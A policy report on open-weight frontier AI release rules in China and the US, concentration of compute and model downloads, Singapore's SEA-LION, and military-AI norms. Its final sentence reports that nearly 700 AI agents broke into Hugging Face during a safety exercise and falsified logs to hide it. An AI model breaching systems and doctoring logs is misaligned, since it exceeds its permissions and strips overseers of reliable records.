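The comparison with other open models is harder to judge. A model weaker than one anyone can already download probably adds little danger, so it makes sense to examine it less. But if every developer followed this rule, one careless release would make it easier for all the others to publish equally dangerous models. *Beyond the Binary*, a policy paper from February 2026, also recommends tiers, but would base them on how safe a developer has shown its model to be.

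### What the United States restricts

The US government has little power over what Chinese companies publish. Its January 2025 licensing rule, since withdrawn, used the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as the Chinese draft but applied only to closed weights. Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026 that the US government still had no legal tool for controlling weights. It has more influence over American companies. According to Shivam, the Department of Commerce directed Anthropic in June to restrict access to Fable 5.

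The government could also put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which limits what American companies may sell them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Listing DeepSeek probably wouldn't keep its models off the internet, since Z.ai published GLM-5.3 while on the list.

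Proposals in Washington have therefore concentrated on who may use Chinese models. In July, officials and lawmakers discussed banning open-weight models by country of origin or requiring labels that state the origin. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no general ban by mid-October, though that month the government made public an order excluding DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. On 20 November the two House committees went further, recommending a ban on all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work, and their removal from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Yeni Şafak, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*).

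These measures could affect publication indirectly, by shrinking the market that Z.ai and others hoped to win through openness. That market is substantial. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

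The House committees concluded that companies choose Chinese models partly because no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. They want a national program that would give American developers public computing power and lawful access to closed frontier models for training. A bill that advanced in September would also promote American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In March, Nvidia formed a coalition with Mistral, Thinking Machines and others to build open frontier models, which would also help Nvidia sell chips. American open releases so far haven't closed the gap, and Amazon's Ergo trailed the frontier by much longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro did.

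### Why publication can't be undone

Moonshot could delete Kimi K3 from Hugging Face, but anyone with a copy could upload it elsewhere. Transpacifica expects that a company ordered to withdraw a model might formally comply by taking down its main copy, with no practical effect. Even Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter defending open release, acknowledges that the original developer cannot control weights once they are released.

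The copies are also hard to find. The House committees compare Chinese models with the Huawei equipment that American phone companies installed, which Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove. A technician can locate a radio on a tower, but a model is harder to trace because another company can rename it, train it further and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from.

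Mistakes therefore last much longer with open weights, since the developer can't block dangerous users or change their copies. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organizations in 14 countries. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that tests for dangerous abilities aren't reliable yet, and that a model wrongly judged safe would spread around the world.

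One company's restraint may also be useful for only a few months. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in April because of its cyber skills. The House committees say that by September an American developer had reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits at a comparable level. They don't name the developer, which may well compete with Z.ai. Epoch's cyber index gave GLM-5.3 a slightly longer lag of six to seven months.

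A company that delays publishing a model can still publish it later, but it can't take back a model it has already published, so there is a good case for waiting when the risks are unclear. The downside is that companies defending their networks may want a strong model that they can inspect, adapt and run privately, which DeepSeek counts as a benefit of open weights in its new policy.

### If new frontier weights stopped appearing

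If every developer stopped publishing frontier models, people would still have Kimi K3 and the other models already online. They could train these models further, connect them to better tools and make smaller versions that run on cheaper machines. They could also keep using closed models through apps, which the Chinese draft would not restrict.

Open models would quickly fall further behind the frontier, though. By Epoch's stricter rule, they were six months behind in early 2026, so a year without new ones would leave them 18 months behind, less whatever users gained by improving the old models. The gap on Epoch's index would grow from 8 points to about 22. If the same relation holds for larger gaps, the frontier model's odds of solving an ARC-AGI puzzle would rise from about 5 times the open model's to more than 80 times.

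The published research would also remain available, and the cost of using it would keep falling. If efficiency triples each year, a model that costs $200 million to build today will cost about $7 million in three years. Many more companies and governments could then build one, and any of them might publish it.

It takes only one. If n developers can build a model and each has an independent chance p of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is

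P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If six developers each have a 20% chance of publishing their strongest model, the chance that at least one does, P, is 74%. With twelve developers, P rises to 93%. But the decisions aren't independent, because Beijing could stop all the Chinese developers at once. If four of the six were Chinese and Beijing stopped them, P would fall to 36%. A Chinese ban would therefore greatly slow the spread of frontier models at present, but it would matter less each year as developers elsewhere became able to build similar ones.

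### What to watch

The final version of the Chinese list will show whether publication keeps its automatic license. How the ministry applies the rule will matter more than the wording, especially if it delays or refuses a release, or starts asking for safety tests before approving one.

The next large models will be the first real test of the threshold. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 will have roughly three trillion parameters, which is over the threshold, and may not appear until early 2027 or later. Moonshot's Kimi K4 could slip to the middle of that year. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

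How long a company waits to publish a model's weights after putting the model online is a better sign of Beijing's intentions than a late release. Z.ai and Moonshot are both struggling with the new American chip rules and with safeguards against distillation, and either could delay a release whatever Beijing wants. Kimi K3's weights were published 11 days after it went online. If Kimi K4 is online for months and its weights still haven't been published, slow training can't be the reason.

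Independent tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro could show whether Moonshot really reduced the model's offensive skills and how much it would cost to restore them. If restoring them costs a few thousand dollars, governments will have less reason to let companies publish weakened versions of their strongest models.

Kotasthane and colleagues expected Chinese restrictions to begin around late 2028, once a few companies dominated the home market, foreign users depended on Chinese technology, and models had become cheap commodities. The October draft came about two years earlier. It is milder than a ban, and Beijing may still wait for those conditions before it refuses to let a company publish.

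## Whether more developers means more widely spread power

People have put hundreds of thousands of adapted versions of open-weight models online. In *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, Kaffee and Longpre (2025) argue that hobbyists, independent researchers and small groups now shape open-source AI more than large companies do. But people who adapt a model depend on the company that trained it, and that company depends on a handful of chip suppliers. Power could therefore be spreading among the people who adapt models while it stays concentrated, or becomes more so, among the companies that train them or supply the chips.

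### Three different changes

When people say that power over AI is spreading, they may mean that a new leader has replaced the old one, that the leader's advantage has shrunk, or that more companies and countries have become capable. Economists have a measure that helps to separate these changes, the effective number of competitors. If competitor i has a share sᵢ of the total, the effective number is

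N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

Ten equal competitors give an N of 10. If one has 91% and the other nine have 1% each, N is only 1.2, because the nine hardly matter.

Suppose one country has 70% of something and another has 30%, so N is 1.7. If they swap places, the leader changes but N is still 1.7. If they draw level, neither leads and N rises to 2. If a third country then takes 20%, leaving the other two with 40% each, N rises to 2.8.

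Each of these three changes has happened in some part of AI. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen replaced Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face in September 2025. The American lead in model quality is shorter than it was in 2023. More than a dozen Chinese organizations have released powerful open-weight models, which does increase the number of groups that can build one.

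### Chips and computing clusters

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. TSMC also does the advanced packaging that joins a chip to its memory, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. The leading makers of that memory are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Nvidia designed the chips that supply over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon designed many of the others. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

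More companies own chips than make them, but ownership has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and some owners, so the exact shares are less certain than the increase. About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10% in China.

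Data centers vary enormously in size, so counting them is a poor way to compare countries' computing capacity. The AI Index lists 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany and 449 in China, which would put Germany ahead of China. Huawei's AI center in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

Universities and governments hold a smaller share of AI computing power than they used to. In a sample of more than 500 AI computing clusters, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies' share rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The sample covers only 10 to 20% of the world's total, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a change that large.

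The best-known developers together use a little over a third of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025, measured in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, OpenAI had 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. That is 6.1 million out of 17.1 million worldwide, according to the AI Index. In principle, this leaves plenty for other developers, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that the top companies may take a much larger share within a few years.

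### Frontier models

The AI Index counts 95 notable models from 2025, which Epoch AI's researchers chose for advancing the state of the art, drawing many citations or having historical significance. The United States produced 50 of them, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom produced one each. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) account for 44% of the models. Academic researchers working without a company produced only one. The number of new models also fell from the year before in every major region, which counts against the idea that the group of leading developers keeps growing.

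A looser standard includes more countries. In Epoch AI's count of all known large-scale models, the United States has over half and China a quarter, but the European Union has 45 models and the United Kingdom 42. Several countries can train a large model, but very few train one near the frontier. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's data to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

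### Open models and their copies

China has overtaken the United States in downloads of open models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) dates the change in total downloads to August 2025 and puts China's lead at more than 400 million by March 2026. The size of the lead depends on which downloads researchers include. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 to Chinese developers and 15.8% to American developers. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports on a study that counted only popular new models and attributed 44.2% of downloads to China, 27.9% to the United States and 13.9% to people with no company behind them.

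Much of China's share belongs to one company, Alibaba. Hugging Face recorded about 2.05 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in 2026 up to mid-August, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). That is about five times as many as Google. The Business Times' *Alibaba's Qwen hits 3 billion downloads, outpacing China and US AI rivals* (2026) compares the same Google and Meta figures with 3 billion for Qwen, but that total includes downloads from other sites. Alibaba has replaced Meta as the leader in open models, and may be further ahead of the others than Meta ever was.

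Counts of Qwen derivatives, models that others have made from Qwen, vary even more. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put them at over 100,000 in March 2026. In August, Hugging Face counted 151,448, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 that month, perhaps because it included other sites. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives on Hugging Face and Meta's had about 58,000. People were adding roughly 200 Qwen derivatives a day.

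A derivative can be a serious piece of work or a quickly made compressed copy. Hugging Face's third-largest source of derivatives, after Alibaba's Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that mostly repackages other developers' models. Kaffee and Longpre think such intermediaries have influence because a compressed version that runs on ordinary machines can affect what people use as much as a major new release. That seems right, but Unsloth can only repackage what Alibaba, Google and others choose to publish.

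Downloads are also a poor guide to how much a model is used. An automated system may download the same file thousands of times, while a company that downloads it once can serve millions of customers from its own computers. Most downloads are of models far from the frontier. baeke.info's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report, says that models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and that no model from 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded. 1.5% of the site's repositories receive 99.2% of the downloads.

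### Who uses the models

The routing service OpenRouter publishes how much text each model handles. In the week to 22 November 2026, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models had been ahead for 30 weeks. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* puts the share of France's Mistral at only 0.6% of volume over twelve months.

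Yicai's figures may understate the use of both Chinese and American models. For a week in September, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) attributed 61 trillion of 127 trillion tokens to Chinese models and 22 trillion to American ones. The remaining 44 trillion is far too much for models from other countries, so Yicai probably included only the top-ranked models in each country's total.

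OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. JDN points out that many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and OpenAI never came first on OpenRouter in any month, despite having about a billion users. Revenue shows nearly the opposite pattern. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Part of the difference is that Chinese models are much cheaper, but the figures also suggest that most paying customers still use American models.

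Applying the formula to countries shows how concentration changes from layer to layer. The calculation treats any unlisted share as belonging to many small contributors.

| What is counted | Largest shares | Effective number of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI chips made | Taiwan, almost all | about 1 |
| AI compute since 2022, by location | United States 72%, China 10% | 1.9 |
| Notable models in 2025 | United States 50, China 30, South Korea 5 | 2.6 |
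| Downloads of popular new open models | China 44%, United States 28% | 3.7 |

The number rises steadily from chips to downloads, but two countries still account for 72% of downloads. Access to chips also matters more than a share of downloads, because a country with no share of downloads could still use other people's models but could hardly use any without chips.

### Who can refuse, withdraw or alter a model

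A small company that controls something essential may have more power than a large one that others can replace. Market shares don't show who can stop whom, so it helps to ask what each group could do to those who depend on it.

| Layer | Who can refuse access | Who can withdraw it later | Who can alter the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chipmakers, designers and governments with export controls | Nobody, once the buyer has the chips | Nobody at this layer |
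| Rented clusters | The cloud company or its government | The cloud company | The developer renting the cluster |
| Closed models | The developer or its government | The developer | The developer |
| Open-weight models | The developer, before release | Nobody | Anyone with the weights and some compute |
| Adapted models | Whoever adapted the model, before release | Nobody | Anyone with the weights and some compute |

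Even some very strong developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, depend on other companies for nearly all the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Google therefore supplies compute to a company whose models compete with its own. It is unlikely to cut Anthropic off suddenly, because it would lose a large customer, but it could favor its own researchers when chips are short.

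CNAS (2026) argues that such shortages give the US government more leverage, because chip production now limits how fast anyone can build AI data centers. But refusing to sell chips to a country doesn't always keep them out. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

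Access is quickest to cut off when a model is closed. The Business Times notes that the US order restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 briefly cut off access from overseas. Foreign customers lost the model at once, however much they had built on it. Such an order would not have affected anyone running a downloaded copy of Qwen.

The two readings of the evidence fit different problems. A government that wants to stop people misusing models has to deal with the lower layers, where anyone can alter a model and nobody can withdraw it. About 200 new Qwen derivatives appear each day, too many for officials to test. A government that wants to affect how the next frontier model is trained has far fewer companies to deal with, nearly all of them in two countries and nearly all using chips from TSMC. The ability to use and change AI has spread widely. There is much less evidence that the ability to build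 the strongest models has spread, and control of the compute they need has become more concentrated since 2024.

### Singapore's national model

Most countries will never train a frontier model, but many hope open models will still give them some independence. Singapore has tried this for longer than most. Its national model, SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), dates from 2023 and is part of a S$70 million program, according to Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*. AI Singapore, the national body that develops it, trained the first versions from scratch and later switched to adapting other developers' models.

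TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that AI Singapore moved from Meta's models to Qwen3-32B in November 2025. Alibaba had trained that model on 36 trillion tokens, and the Singapore version was trained on another 100 billion in Southeast Asian languages. For a model of fixed size, training compute grows in proportion to the amount of text, so the extra training took about 1/360 of the compute Alibaba had already used. AI Singapore contributed regional data and ran the tests.

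The next version depended on Qwen even more. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, from May 2026, describes starting with a Qwen model of 27 billion parameters. The team then distilled a larger Qwen model into it, using instructions in seven regional languages. In testing, an open-weight OpenAI model graded the new model's conversations. The new model runs on a single H100 chip, and its license lets anyone use or change it.

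Singapore gains a lot from this. Alibaba can't switch the model off, and hospitals or courts can run it without sending their data abroad. Thian writes in *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* that SEA-LION has helped migrant workers in Thailand with cross-border legal disputes. Singapore also has its own test of how well models understand the region, which foreign developers now use to show that their products work there. Leslie Teo, who leads SEA-LION, told Taiwan's Business Weekly that sovereignty in AI means having a choice, so that Singapore can go elsewhere if a supplier charges too much. Teo puts even more value on the engineers who have learned to train models, because they can tell whether a model is good or just well marketed.

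AI Singapore has tried to keep that choice open by building versions on Llama, Google's Gemma, Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus. Teo says that in the worst case the team could train a model from scratch again. That model would probably be much weaker. The whole S$70 million program costs roughly a quarter of the $200 million that Kotasthane and colleagues estimate for training one frontier open-weight model.

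Singapore still has no say in how strong the next free model will be. Computer Weekly's *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.7 Max at inaugural Singapore conference* reports that Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen 3.7-Max, in Singapore in May 2026 and kept the model closed. Singapore can buy access like any other customer, but it can't build a national version of the model. Singapore also lacks Alibaba's training data and full methods. Those who are free to alter a model also become responsible for making it safe. AI Singapore warns that its May version has had no safety training and leaves that work to whoever uses it. Business Weekly notes that most AI services in Singapore still run on products from companies such as Google, IBM and OpenAI, and doubts that the country would earn even a passing grade for independence.

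Ukraine has made a similar choice, building its national model on Gemma. Ukraine's acting digital minister defines sovereignty as "owning the adaptation layer" in a foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026). The institute advises middle powers against training national models from scratch, because such models soon fall behind. But it also warns that a country may take on a supplier's cloud services and chips along with its model. Huawei, for example, sells DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa. The institute also warns that a country may build so many applications around one family of models that leaving becomes expensive. Singapore seems fairly safe from this, since it has already changed its base model more than once, but a ministry with fewer engineers might find switching much harder.

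Chatham House thinks the industry could still become multipolar, as governments spend more on defense AI and look for suppliers they trust. A fall in investment at the frontier would help, because attention might move to cheaper open models that are good enough for most work. Chatham House calls this scenario speculative and accepts that the United States and China are firmly ahead at the frontier. The scenario is most plausible for military software and other specialized products, where a smaller country's data and experience matter more, and it would do little to change who makes the chips.

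## Who sets norms for military AI when no one stays ahead

Singapore and Ukraine build on other countries' models, but they can still refuse to sign a declaration or vote against a resolution at the United Nations (UN). A country with the best models therefore needs other states to agree before its preferences become norms. One view is that it should seek agreement while it is ahead, because other countries want its technology and will accept conditions to get it. The opposing view is that rules tied to one country's lead weaken as it loses that lead, so the rules must also benefit the countries behind it. If leads last only months, the first approach leaves very little time to reach agreement.

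### How norms spread

Fang and Zhang's work on leadership gives some support to both views. They say rivals can quickly overturn an advantage in AI, so a leader needs alliances and standards to make its influence last. But they think other states follow only when they gain something, such as infrastructure, market access or security. They describe the European Union as ahead in regulating AI but not a leader, because few countries outside it have adopted its rules. A country that is ahead also has to choose between keeping its technology to itself, which protects its advantage for a while, and opening it up so that others adopt its standards.

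The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out the best-known theory of how norms spread in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They describe a life cycle with three stages. First, campaigners and a few governments try to persuade other states that a norm is right. Then many states adopt it quickly, in a cascade, often because they want to look respectable or fit in. Finally, states build the norm into laws, military manuals and professional training until few people question it.

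Finnemore and Sikkink think the cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have adopted the norm. It also depends on "critical states", without which the norm can't achieve its purpose. For the ban on land mines, these included countries that made mines. About 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported that ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December. A third of the UN's current 193 members is about 65 states. For military AI, the critical states probably include the United States and China, which train nearly all the frontier models, and countries such as Russia and Israel that already use AI in war.

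A short lead makes it harder to win over a critical state that is also a rival, because the rival can simply wait. Suppose it looks H months ahead. If it refuses the leader's terms, it spends T months behind, when the best terms it can get are worth b, and the rest of the time as an equal, when they are worth e. On average, refusing gives it

(b × T + e × (H − T)) / H,

and the leader has to offer more than that. If b is 0, e is 100 and the rival looks ten years ahead, a rival that expects to be behind for four years should accept anything above 60. A rival that expects to be behind for seven months should hold out for more than 94, which is nearly what it would get as an equal.

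This calculation assumes that a rival that catches up stays level. In AI, the leader usually has a better model by the time a follower matches its old one, so the real threshold is probably lower than 94. The leader could also improve its offer by adding chips or access to its models.

But the leader may not want to make an offer. According to CBS News, Trump told reporters in September why he didn't want to share AI with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A government that expects to stay ahead has little reason to accept limits on itself. If it changes its mind only when rivals get close, it has less to offer them.

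### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call this period a rare case in which influential people in a country with a monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

In December 1945, Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy, although the Soviets had put the subject last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. In March 1946, a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, finished a detailed plan with help from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

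Bernard Baruch made important changes to the American proposal before presenting it to the UN in June 1946. An international authority would control uranium mining and nuclear plants, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once other countries had promised not to build any and accepted inspections. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. Negotiations had failed by the end of the year.

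The Baruch Plan is a clear example of a leader trying to set the rules while it was ahead. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb and had little reason to accept a plan that would stop it while the Americans still had theirs. But Zaidi and Dafoe think other reasons were enough for the plan to fail anyway. The two countries had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the American administration had lost hope in international control by mid-1946.

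Later efforts were much more modest. The UN commission closed in 1952, and in 1957 a weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, took on part of its purpose, as *you need to know about the baruch plan* recounts. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons came in 1968, after five countries had tested bombs. States that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work toward disarmament. Nearly every country eventually joined, although France and China did not join until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

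The treaty supports the second view, since it offered the followers something and has outlasted the American monopoly by decades. It also served the five nuclear powers well, because they kept their bombs while other countries promised not to build any. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* draws a similar lesson from the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles despite their bitter rivalry. The two countries were roughly equal in nuclear strength by then.

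Rough equality between countries may help less in setting norms for military AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country can strike back after a nuclear attack, more weapons add little, and that AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. Two nuclear powers could therefore stop at rough equality without giving up much, while two equal AI powers might each still gain a lot by pulling ahead. Outsiders can also detect nuclear tests and missile sites more easily than they can check what an AI model does. Governments controlled early nuclear research, whereas private companies develop most AI.

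### Declarations on military AI

The United States tried to set norms for military AI when its lead was unusually long. In February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Biden administration launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it make legally non-binding promises to check that AI weapons are legal, test them, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, many of them American allies, but China and Russia had not. GPT-4 led other models for about a year, so if a technological lead could get rivals to accept a norm, this was a good time for it.

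The administration announced the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea started the summit series, and each summit has produced its own non-binding document.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
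| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) gives the totals for 2023 and 2024. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending the third summit signed, and the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45. In 2024, support was close to the third of states at which Finnemore and Sikkink would expect a norm cascade, but it then fell by at least a quarter.

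The American decision is the easiest to explain because it followed a change of government. The United States endorsed the first two documents under Biden and refused the third under Trump. A lost lead doesn't fit the timing, since the American lead over China in public models has stayed in single-digit months on almost every measure since early 2025. Dawn reports that some delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made other countries hesitate too.

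China's reasons are less clear. According to Just Security, its main objection in Seoul in 2024 was to wording about human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. China still didn't endorse the 2026 A Coruña document, which doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so the objection that may have mattered in Seoul can't explain that decision.

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but fear their adversaries won't accept them. Short leads should make this worse, since a government that is only months ahead has less room to restrain itself. But the same dilemma existed in 2024, when more than 60 countries signed, so it can't fully explain the fall in signatories.

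The document's content is another possible reason. Yasmin Afina, of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. REAIM (2026) calls for structured training before soldiers use a system, records that investigators can follow afterward, and a named official in charge of responsible AI. It also calls for software that advises commanders to support human judgment rather than replace it, and warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it.

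Even so, the document leaves out three of the five main recommendations from REAIM's own expert commission, which RSIS lists as a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for talks, and a central network of experts. RSIS thinks middle powers could keep the summits going without the United States and China, but it isn't clear that anyone will host a fourth.

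The Netherlands and South Korea have also brought military AI to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolutions on it in 2024 and 2025. A separate 2025 resolution addressed the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, including the United States and China, which are rivals in AI but share an interest in keeping control of their own arsenals.

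### The autonomous weapons talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for about 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike, so the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Some of these weapons don't use AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

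The convention's seventh review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, after a night of arguments over a few words. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. InfoCom, a Greek news site, reports that Russian objections over procedure had already forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

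The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the compromise a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The committee wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

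Well over a third of states support a rule. In October, 163 countries, or 84% of UN members, backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. About 100 countries want binding rules soon, which is still about half of the members. But several of the critical states have not agreed.

Short AI leads explain very little of this dispute, which began about a decade before today's models appeared. Russia isn't close to the AI frontier, but the consensus rule let it do more than almost anyone to slow the talks. Fighting a war doesn't automatically turn a government against limits either. Ukraine's forces use such weapons against Russia, yet Ukraine supported a binding protocol, or was at least willing to accept one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

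Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) say in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that disagreement over definitions has been one of the main obstacles to regulation. The United States has defined autonomous weapons as those that can identify, select and engage targets without further help from an operator. Critics say this could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, which armed forces have used for decades. Other definitions cover only weapons that learn beyond human expectations without any human help, which excludes most of the systems now in use.

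Simmons-Edler and colleagues would apply stricter oversight to any system that needs modern AI to work and uses that AI to help decide on or advise about lethal force. This would cover both a drone that picks its own targets and software that recommends targets to a commander, even if a human approves every strike. These criteria avoid arguments over the word "autonomous", but armed forces might resist them more because they would also cover systems those forces already depend on, such as Maven.

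InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere. Governments did this for the land-mine treaty, after talks under the same convention had failed to produce a ban. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and five countries bordering Russia have recently left it. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could probably agree on a treaty fairly quickly, but it would have much less effect if the largest armed forces stayed out.

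### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Biden and Xi both said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) stresses that this wasn't a formal agreement. Each government thought restraint was in its own interest and would have kept to it whatever the other did. The two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

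Two months earlier, China had refused to endorse the Seoul document, mainly because of its wording on the same subject. Beijing may have been willing to make the commitment next to the American president, as an equal, but not in a document from a process run by American allies. The exact wording could also have made the difference. Either way, the commitment doesn't depend on who has the better models, because a country with worse models has just as much to fear from a computer that launches missiles by mistake.

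MacCarthy and Schonander note that after a summit in Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments. At the next summit, in Washington in September, the two governments established those talks and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. InfoCom notes that the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

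On 10 or 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a direct alert channel would let the United States and China promptly warn each other of a serious incident. He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the governments were still developing the channel on 12 November.

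Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a US-China AI incident channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one warns the other, and assign technical staff to handle the warnings. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a recent case in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done.

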